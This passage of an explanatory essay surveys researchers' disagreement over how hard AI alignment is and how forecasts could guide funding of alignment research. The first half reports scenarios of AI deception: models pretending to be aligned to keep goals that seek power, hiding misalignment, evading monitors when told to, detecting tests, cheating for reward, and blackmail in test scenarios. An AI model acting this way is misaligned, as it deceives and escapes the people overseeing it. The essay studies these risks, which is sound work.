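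Leike also thinks researchers can now measure progress in several areas. For scalable oversight, he uses the "performance gap recovered". Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, a strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%, and the same model trained only with the weak supervisor's help gets 80%. The method has recovered (80 − 60)/(90 − 60), or two-thirds, of the gap. But this calculation requires knowing the correct answers. Leike says his team hasn't made much progress on hard tasks without a clear standard of success, despite working on them for much of 2025.

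He calls current work alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. His plan requires people to build an AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, but not to align superintelligence themselves. He thinks they will be able to check the system's work because it is in their own field.

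Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned but is less reassured by it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he revisits three threats he had assigned probabilities to in early 2024.

| Threat | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
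| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona, a character the model can play | 10–15% | Happening, but so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet, and still the most worrying |

The long tasks in the last row might include running a company. Success at such tasks often involves gaining money and influence, so training may reward a model for seeking them. If the model came to pursue them as ends in themselves, it might pretend to be aligned so that developers wouldn't change its goals. Hubinger thinks alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme on Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, and that researchers have seen little evidence against this.

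He also considers prediction part of the solution. When people can no longer check a model's behaviour, they will need training methods they trust in advance, so researchers have to become "very good at making advance predictions about how models will generalize". They could practise on model organisms, which are models they deliberately misalign in a known way.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

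In 2023, while at OpenAI, Leike told 80,000 Hours that the alignment problem was "pretty likely" to be solvable with his approach. One of his reasons was that judging work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research, so AI systems could produce much of the research and people could judge it. Bowkis and colleagues have since disputed this for research whose results nobody can test.

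Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, says in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly for the higher stakes. He considers adversarial robustness, dishonesty and cheating for reward unsolved. He expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments that turn more computing power into better honesty, obedience and monitoring, and does not think alignment is missing "one clever idea". If he is right, alignment scores may follow scaling trends that forecasters can extend. His "fake" graphs cannot be used for such forecasts because he drew them from intuition rather than data.

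For Barak, the most important good news is that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use models to monitor other models. Evidence of scheming would change his assessment. He thinks it would then be hard even to measure how aligned models were, because they can already often tell when someone is testing them.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan assumes that AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, researchers could test safety methods on models only slightly weaker than the ones that will need them. The plan also includes a second layer of defence, such as monitoring and limits on what a model can access, in case the model is misaligned. O'Brien and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute have endorsed AI control, the field that develops such defences. People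 can support control without any firm view of how soon alignment methods will work, because control is meant to limit the damage if those methods fail.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK institute are more cautious than Leike about handing alignment research to AI. They argue that AI agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments. Leike expects human experts to catch the important mistakes of an AI system that is about as good as they are, while Bowkis and colleagues expect some to get through because human judgement is unreliable on the questions the AI would be answering.

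### Researchers who think present methods may be enough

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on AI safety at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, left his job in December 2025. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he expects current methods to be enough. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argues that the classic warnings were that training would give AI systems goals that people don't share, whereas the systems he observes are "really nice and somewhat naive". He says he is fairly but not fully convinced, and asks critics for counter-evidence.

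He gives two main reasons. One is that language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they understand human values fairly well before developers train them to be helpful. The other is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than the models before them.

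Garriga-Alonso's claim is narrower than the title of his essay. In a research statement for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he says alignment is solved "for models in the current paradigm" but future models still carry some risk. He says researchers have to deal with that risk by forecasting what those models will be like and fixing problems before they appear, so he relies on prediction as much as Hubinger does.

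David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had advocated mathematical guarantees for AI systems. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he expected and is optimistic about using trusted AI systems to oversee stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that simple scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although he thinks much will break once models are far beyond human level.

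### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, spent many years on the mathematical theory of building AI systems with reliable goals. At the end of 2020 it reported that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The failure of MIRI's programme is only modest evidence for that forecast, since most of the field was using different methods.

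Nate Soares, a long-time leader of MIRI, explained part of the reasoning in 2022. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly carry over to many new areas while its alignment does not. He thought this would probably break many of the properties researchers had built in, and that most research at the time didn't address it. He has said that his pessimism comes less from the technical difficulty of alignment than from how few people work on the parts he considers central. In their 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky argue that current training methods give AI systems a tangle of strange motives that happen to produce good behaviour during training.

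The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agreement to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. ControlAI lobbies lawmakers to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Both groups treat a timely solution to alignment as too uncertain to rely on. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the campaign group Evitable, similarly argued on the podcast For Humanity that research alone won't be enough, and said the world has less than five years to change course.

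Some campaigners' arguments are as much about institutions as about science. Michael Dickens (2026) writes in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that developers could succeed on their present course only through luck, and that he can't see how the chance of extinction could be below 25%. Hubinger is confident that companies would cope if alignment were only as hard as making steam engines safe. Dickens disagrees, because he thinks governments and developers don't take the danger seriously enough.

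Researchers fall on both sides of the dispute. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Barak calls society's lack of preparation perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he thinks a pause is impractical and isn't confident that governments would use the time well.

### Do results on current models carry over?

Leike and Garriga-Alonso expect stronger models to arrive in small steps, so developers can adjust their methods as they go. Soares expects at least one step to be so large that earlier methods stop working. Hubinger is somewhere between them. He thinks people will gradually lose the ability to check what models do, and that training on longer tasks will create new reasons for models to deceive, but his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

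Researchers could test part of this by training a series of models to run simulated businesses, giving each model ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last and all of them the same standard safety training. Before the largest run, both sides would record how often they expect the model to seek money or power that its task doesn't require, and how often they expect it to hide this from its overseers. Low rates throughout the series should make Hubinger less worried about training on long tasks. A sudden rise in the largest model should worry Garriga-Alonso and Leike, because the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

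Someone who agrees with Soares could reply that even the largest model was too weak to reach the sharp left turn. That might be true, but if no feasible experiment comes close enough to test the theory, it can't help anyone predict when the danger will start. MIRI would need to say in advance roughly how capable a model has to be for a good result to count as evidence of safety.

### Are the measured failures the important ones?

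The fall in agentic misalignment is real progress on a failure that researchers had identified and could test for. Hubinger worries that these failures have been unusually easy to find, because the models usually wrote their bad intentions in their chain of thought and researchers could bring out the behaviour in artificial scenarios. Better models may hide their misalignment more skilfully. He also argues that a weak model does poorly when it imitates a superintelligence, so training favours other characters, some of them copied from fiction about AI. As the model improves, training may begin to favour its idea of how a real superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned character of that kind would be much harder to detect than a blackmailing AI copied from fiction.

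Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, which makes one of the easy methods of detection less reliable. However, the tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors show only that it can do so, not that it has a hidden motive.

A record of failures in ordinary use would help settle this dispute. For each serious incident over the next few years, an independent group could check whether the developer had tested for that kind of failure before release and what rate it had found. Hubinger and MIRI should trust the measurements more if most incidents were of kinds that had been tested for and occurred about as often as the results suggested, while Leike should trust them less if most were of kinds that nobody had tested for, or for which tests had found a rate near zero. The record would miss any failure that a model concealed, so the group could also use interpretability tools to look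 for concealed failures in a sample of models that had passed every behavioural test.

### When does a surprise count against a theory?

Dalrymple cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from about 45% to about 6.5%, which lowers the odds by a factor of about 12. If the good behaviour of current models were his only reason, he would have to think that behaviour about 12 times more likely in a world where humanity survives than in one where AI wipes humanity out.

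Other people can see the same behaviour and hardly change their minds. Suppose someone thinks dangerous AI would probably behave well at this stage anyway, and gives good behaviour a 90% chance if AI will eventually cause extinction and a 100% chance if it won't. If she starts with a 45% estimate of extinction, she should lower it only to 42%. Her reasoning is sound if she really expected good behaviour beforehand. Hubinger's lower estimate of the danger from training on text reflects a theory that passed this kind of check. He and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that such training would produce a system that predicts text, without goals of its own, and he thinks larger models have supported this.

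People also disagree about which results a theory needs to explain. In an online exchange, Steinhardt discussed whether larger models cope better or worse with data unlike their training data. He had wrongly guessed worse, and he thought the result taught him something about neural networks. Yudkowsky replied that neither answer would have told him much about alignment. He expected any AGI to apply its abilities well in new situations, but worried that its alignment wouldn't carry over as well. By that reasoning, Steinhardt's surprise has no bearing on MIRI's theory. But if a theory's supporters call every result either predictable or irrelevant, no experiment can count against the theory unless they say in advance which results they expect.

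A forecasting contest on how models generalise could fix this. Organisers would choose perhaps forty experiments like the one that revealed emergent misalignment, and people from MIRI, the laboratories and Garriga-Alonso's camp would give a probability for each result before anyone ran the experiments. If MIRI's forecasters had clearly better Brier scores, the optimists should take their theory more seriously. If the optimists won, MIRI should be less confident that it understands how alignment fails. If neither side beat a simple base rate, both should rely less on their theories when they make predictions about systems that nobody has built.

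### Who has to prove what?

Garriga-Alonso asks his critics for evidence that alignment will fail, while PauseAI wants developers to show that it will succeed before they continue. When evidence is too scarce for either side to prove its case, the outcome can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Transformer quotes him as saying that they need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. A millionfold reduction from Dalrymple's lower figure of 5% would bring the risk to one in 20 million. Nobody can estimate the risk anywhere near that precisely, so Russell's standard would rule out advanced AI for now even if Dalrymple is right.

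The companies largely judge their own success. The AI Futures Project describes Leike as one of the key people responsible for both solving the technical problems and deciding whether they "have in fact been solved". He may well decide honestly, but he would be doing so inside a company that is competing with others. A campaigner who demanded certainty would create the opposite problem, because no research result could satisfy her.

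Evidence can't fully settle who should bear the burden of proof, since that depends partly on how much risk people will accept for the benefits of AI, but it can show how reliable the companies' judgement is. Independent reviewers with full access to a series of new models could assess them without seeing the developers' conclusions. Both sets of assessments could then be compared with how the models behave in use. Campaigners would have less reason to insist on outside proof if the developers' assessments held up as well as the reviewers'. If the reviewers repeatedly found serious problems in models that developers had cleared, the companies could no longer reasonably ask to judge their own models.

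## Using predictions to evaluate and fund alignment research

Funders must choose projects while researchers still disagree about how hard alignment is. In experiments so far, both experts and AI models have often been only slightly better than chance at picking research that works. Predictions this weak can still be worth paying for, depending on what they cost and what else the funder could do with the money.

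### What a weak predictor is worth

Suppose 10% of the proposals a funder receives would succeed, and a reviewer approves 64% of those and 36% of the ones that would fail. Out of 1,000 proposals, she approves 64 of the 100 that would succeed and 324 of the 900 that would fail. So about 16% of the proposals she approves (64 of 388) would succeed. A funder with money for 50 projects could then expect about eight successes by choosing from the approved proposals, instead of five by choosing at random from all of them.

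This reviewer is about as accurate as the AI system that beat the experts in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If she saw one good and one bad proposal, and tossed a coin whenever she gave both the same verdict, she would pick the good one 64% of the time.

To see whether her help is worth the cost, let *b* be the share of proposals that would succeed, *t* the share of good proposals she approves, and *f* the share of bad ones she approves. Each project costs *c* and each review costs *r*. Choosing at random costs *c*/*b* per success. With the reviewer, the funder pays *r* for every proposal she reads and *c* for every one she approves, and gets *bt* successes per proposal read. This lowers the cost per success if

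*r*/*c* < (1 − *b*)(*t* − *f*).

For this reviewer, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.28, or about 25%, so a review is worth paying for if it costs less than about a quarter of what the project costs. The same formula applies to any check made before the main spending, including a small trial.

| Check | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Funded projects that succeed | Most the check can cost, as a share of the project |
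|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 10% | – |
| Very weak reviewer | 54% | 46% | 12% | 7% |
| Reviewer in the example | 64% | 36% | 16% | 25% |
| Informative trial | 90% | 10% | 50% | 72% |

The cost of review includes the time applicants spend writing. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. At $75 an hour that is $8,700, which is already more than a very weak reviewer is worth on a $100,000 project, though it is a minor expense on a $1 million project. Switching to a lottery saves this time only if the lottery requires shorter proposals.

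Trials are better than reviews when they are informative and take few resources. If a trial settles whether an idea works, reviewing the idea first makes sense only when the review takes less than a quarter of the resources the trial would. Few reviews take that little when a trial needs only half an hour on one chip, as it did for Chen and colleagues' automated researchers. *Exploit or Explore?* gives some evidence from structural biology, where laboratories try to determine the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. In simulations, the laboratories' output and citations fell substantially when they stopped running exploratory trials. Many alignment projects, though, have no result as easy to recognize as a molecule's structure.

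The formula also assumes that the funder has more good proposals than it can fund. In the example, about 6% of the rejected proposals would have succeeded. If one success is worth more than 17 times the cost of a project, the funder should pay for the rejected ones too, as long as the money lasts. Funders may face this choice as budgets grow. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the philanthropic adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total.

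### How well funders have predicted results

Medicine has the most evidence. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists give each application a percentile score, and lower is better. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an analysis of about 130,000 funded grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

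In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. If someone drew one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the grant with the better score would be the more-cited one only 54% of the time. Scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced no citations.

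These findings are compatible, since it is easier to tell strong applications from mediocre ones than to rank the strong ones. Even within the narrower range, each extra point was associated with about ten fewer citations on average. The total difference is large over thousands of grants, but grants with the same score varied so much that the score was almost useless for judging any single one. Some of the average difference may also not reflect reviewers' skill. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and later grants tended to have better scores because NIH had become more selective.

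Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show how many good projects the panels turned away. Still, the evidence overall is fairly consistent. *Registered report protocol* quotes a recent literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

An applicant's record may predict more. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* draws on 42,905 reviews of 13,303 applications. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with how much applicants later published, while measures of the applicants' past publications and citations were the strongest predictors. This is partly because prolific researchers tend to stay prolific, whether or not their work is important. An applicant's record is also less useful in alignment, where many applicants have only a few years of work.

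Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) can attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that by March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

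The score separates into three parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is tiny. The last term is the uncertainty in the events themselves, about half of which happened. The middle term, resolution, measures how well the forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't. Its maximum for these events was 0.25. Someone would get a resolution of 0.037 by sorting the predictions into two equal groups, with 69% coming true in one and 31% in the other. Staff were overconfident when they gave chances above 90%, since only about half of those events happened, but that finding is based on eight predictions.

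There are reasons to discount the overall result. The people who made the predictions usually scored them, and chose which ones to make. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. The grants covered everything from hen welfare to vaccines, and many predictions were about hiring or whether Open Philanthropy would renew the grant. But staff typically spent seconds or minutes on each prediction, so they might do better with more effort. GiveWell, which recommends charities, later reviewed the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had resolved. It considered its score reasonable but thought the exercise needed a lot of work to become useful.

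*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the closest thing to a retrospective on alignment grants. The fund supports work on AI safety and related causes. Sempere searched for public evidence of what 23 grants, worth $803,650, had achieved after at least two years.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
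| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The outcomes of six are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Some of the grants were not for research, including one for videos about alignment and another for a community centre in Moscow. Recipients who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better, which fits the evidence on applicants' track records.

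Sempere found the rate intuitively disappointing, but noted that it might be right for a fund that takes risks. The table isn't enough to tell whether the rate was good, because that depends on how likely the projects were to succeed. A success rate of 50% would be excellent for projects with a 20% chance and poor for projects with an 80% chance. The fund had published reasons for its grants, but Sempere found some of them opaque, and "as expected" was his own judgement.

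### Choosing a funding method

The right way to fund a project depends on how much the funder can know beforehand. A funder who can describe the result she wants and the steps towards it can pay in stages and stop if a stage goes badly. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, did this in Safeguarded AI, a programme to build AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams first had three and a half months to write full proposals for the machine learning part. Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, one non-profit would then receive £18 million.

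ARIA cancelled the competition for that award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders thought they would more likely than not choose nobody. ARIA (2025) explained that they also now expected many of the capabilities they had planned to fund to arrive "soon by default". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* records that the £18 million went to the programme's software tools instead.

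ARIA had divided the work into stages, so it could change course after paying only for proposals rather than the whole project. It did so because of a forecast about AI capabilities, based on the last four or five leading models, and not because a team had missed a milestone. If ordinary AI development doesn't produce what the programme needs, ARIA will have saved money but lost time.

An open call works better when a funder can recognise competent proposals but can't predict which ones will succeed. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas, starting with a short expression of interest, and expected to spend about $40 million. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes the work behind such calls, which includes long literature reviews and interviews with outside experts about a project's importance, neglectedness and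 tractability. The 2025 call spread the money over many research directions, so misjudging one would affect only part of the money.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners launched another open call, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the second stage and 60 received grants. The fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The recipients include economists studying incentives and physicists working on more predictable training methods.

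AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the selection rules. Applicants described the problem in up to 500 words, and AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their plans with an adviser before a separate panel assessed them. The first stage eliminated seven in eight applicants, so most of the selection depended on short statements.

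AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their milestones. This protects it from paying for work that isn't done, but it may still pay for ideas that fail. AISI announced the grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. A second round was due that summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

If reviewers can remove weak proposals but can't rank the rest, a funder can choose among the rest at random. Fang and colleagues suggest this for NIH. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, with reviewers deciding only whether a proposal is viable and could transform its field. The Volkswagen Foundation has tried a version that first funds the few proposals reviewers agree are best. Of 126 Explorer Grant applicants who answered a survey, 63%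 considered a lottery acceptable for exploratory research, but only 40% did for other grants.

A prize is useful when a funder can recognise a solution but can't guess who will find it or how. The US defence research agency DARPA ran competitions like this for self-driving vehicles, and Anthropic's payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks work similarly. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center tried a prize on a harder problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which had no accepted test for a solution. Its researchers judged proposals by looking for counterexamples. They received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The problem is still unsolved, so the prizes went to ideas the judges found promising.

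Competitors for a prize also have to pay for their own work, which favours well-funded laboratories. The same is true of retrospective payment, in which a funder rewards finished research without having set a target, as the Nobel Prize does. Funders can then judge the work when more is known, which could suit conceptual research whose value is hard to see at first. But Nobel committees can wait decades, while alignment researchers may need to know within a few years which ideas were right.

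Finally, a funder who can't predict even which questions will matter can support researchers for a long time and let them choose what to study. Germany's Max Planck Society picks its institute directors for their past research and gives them an annual lump sum to study whatever they choose. Gigerenzer and colleagues consider the model successful on many measures over more than a century, but note that it supports few people and that 250 of the 304 directors in 2021 were men. An alignment funder would have to make such long commitments to much younger researchers, with less evidence about them.

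### Which part of a project to do first

Predictions are also useful after a project is funded. Steinhardt, who ran the forecasting contest, recommends ordering the parts of a project by how much information they give per unit of time. When every part has to work, that means starting with the part most likely to reveal failure relative to the time it takes.

Suppose a team wants to build a lie detector for a large model. Collecting a good set of planted lies would take 12 weeks and has a 90% chance of working. Checking whether lies leave a readable trace in a small model would take two weeks and has a 50% chance of finding one. The chance that both steps work is 45% in either order. If the team collects the lies first, it should expect to spend 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 weeks before it finishes both steps or gives up. If it starts with the check, it should expect to spend 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 weeks.

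To choose the order, the team can divide each step's chance of failure by its length. That gives 0.1/12, or 0.8% a week, for the collection and 0.5/2, or 25% a week, for the check, so the check should come first. This calculation assumes the team discovers a failure only at the end of a step. If failure could become apparent at any moment at a steady rate, the figure to compare is

λ = ln(1/*p*)/*T*,

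where *p* is the step's chance of success and *T* is how long it takes.

The two versions can rank tasks differently in close cases. Steinhardt compares an easy task that takes 30 minutes and works 90% of the time with a hard one that takes four hours and works 40% of the time. The first version puts the easy task first, because that order saves 24 minutes on average instead of 18. The second ranks the hard task slightly higher. The order hardly matters here, but it matters a lot for the lie detector, where the risks per week differ thirtyfold.

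Steinhardt also advises looking for a quick way to test a step before completing it. For example, the team could collect 100 lies in a few days to see whether they are convincing. He says he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average, though he credits other changes too.

A funder can apply the rule by tying the first payment to the riskiest step that is cheap to carry out. In the first phase of ARIA's competition, teams wrote technical and organisational plans, from which ARIA would have learned more about the teams than about whether the research could succeed.

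### Telling a bad bet from bad luck

A bad bet is one the funder shouldn't have made, given what she could have known at the time. Most good bets on ambitious research will still fail, so a single result is almost no help in telling good bets from bad ones. If a careful funder picks projects with a 20% chance of success and a careless funder picks projects with a 5% chance, the careful funder's grants will fail 80% of the time and the careless funder's 95% of the time.

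Many grants together are more informative. The careful funder would see 20 grants all fail about 1% of the time, and the careless one 36% of the time, so 20 failures favour carelessness by about 31 to 1. This assumes the grants are independent, so it wouldn't hold if all 20 relied on sparse autoencoders.

The calculation also requires the funder's estimate that each grant had a 20% chance. If she tries to remember her estimate afterwards, the outcome will probably influence her, so she should write it down when she makes the grant. Vague forecasts are no use for this calculation. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too imprecise to judge.

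Separate forecasts for different parts of a project make a failure easier to interpret. For a grant on eliciting latent knowledge, the funder might record three forecasts.

- There is an 85% chance that the team will still be working on the project after a year.
- If it is, there is a 40% chance that its method will recover the planted secret in at least half of the test models.
- If it does, there is a 25% chance that the method will also work on a kind of secret the team has never seen.

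If the lead researcher leaves after four months, only the first forecast was wrong, and nobody has learned much about the method. If the team works for the full year and recovers nothing, the funder should think less of the method but still ask why it failed. Steinhardt warns that researchers often abandon an approach after trying one version of it, even though the failure came from a detail they could have changed.

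Someone other than the person who made the grant should score the forecasts. AISI already asks applicants for deliverables and a timeline, and reviews a final report from each project. If it also asked for probabilities, it could check whether the applicants' forecasts were better than its own staff's.

None of this shows whether the funder rejected good projects. To find out, she could fund a few rejected proposals at random and compare them with the approved ones. But she would need more than 400 projects in each group to reliably distinguish a 16% success rate from a 10% one, and the Alignment Project funded 60 in total. Funders would have to pool their records or compare the groups on a more common outcome than success, such as reaching a first milestone.

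### Does this starve conceptual work?

A funder who rewards predictable results may neglect research that nobody can test yet. Some evidence supports this concern. When 142 faculty members at a medical research university evaluated 150 proposals, they ranked the more novel ones lower, and doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the effect. In alignment, this bias could be harmful if the decisive progress will be conceptual, as some researchers believe.

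Ranking projects by their chance of success alone would be a mistake, because it ignores how much each result would be worth. Suppose an empirical project has a 40% chance of a result worth 2 units, and a theoretical one has a 2% chance of a result worth 100. On average, the empirical project is worth 0.8 units and the theoretical one 2. But the 2% estimate is mostly guesswork. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance, and at 0.5% the theoretical project is worth only 0.5 units, less than the empirical one.

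One solution is to set aside a fixed share of the budget for such work and use different selection methods within it. The European Union, for example, gives about 17% of its €95.5 billion research programme to the European Research Council, which lets scientists choose their own questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that patent applications later cited 40% of the council's projects, and that it funded work on mRNA cancer vaccines years before COVID-19. These examples show that research without a planned use can become useful, but they don't establish that 17% is the right share, since there is no comparison with what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

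The analogy with alignment is also imperfect because doctors could see that mRNA vaccines worked, whereas some conceptual alignment research may never face a comparable test before people have to rely on it. A lottery or a long fellowship avoids the problem of choosing what to fund, but somebody still has to judge whether the resulting theory is correct. A funder who sets aside money for theory should therefore spend some of it on critics and on designing experiments to test theoretical claims.

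### Planning on progress or waiting for it

Developers and governments also have to decide how far to rely on unfinished safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment plan depended on that research being finished in time. Rules such as PauseAI's proposed halt, or the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped, instead require developers to wait for results.

Suppose a developer expects to finish a model in two years and thinks there is an 80% chance that the oversight method it needs will be ready by then. If it releases the model on schedule either way, it has a 20% chance of doing so without a working method.

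Now suppose the company waits until the method works. If a late method has an even chance of arriving in each following year, the average wait is two years when the method is late, or about five months across all cases. An average delay of five months may be worth accepting to avoid a 20% chance of a catastrophe. But the wait could be much longer, and the method may never arrive. If the company waits alone, a less careful competitor may also release a similar model first, which is one reason campaigners want the rule to apply to everyone.

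A waiting rule also needs a test of whether the method works. If the test wrongly passes a quarter of the methods that don't work, the developer's 20% risk falls to 5% instead of zero. If the developer repeats the test every few months, an ineffective method has more chances to pass by luck. Nobody knows the test's error rate for very advanced systems, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give. The developer may also be the one choosing the test.

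Forecasts can still help someone who follows such a rule decide how much to spend on alternatives. If one method has a 60% chance of being ready in time and an unrelated one has a 30% chance, funding both raises the chance of having at least one from 60% to 72%. If both depend on the same untested assumption, the second may add almost nothing, and the money would be better spent testing the assumption.
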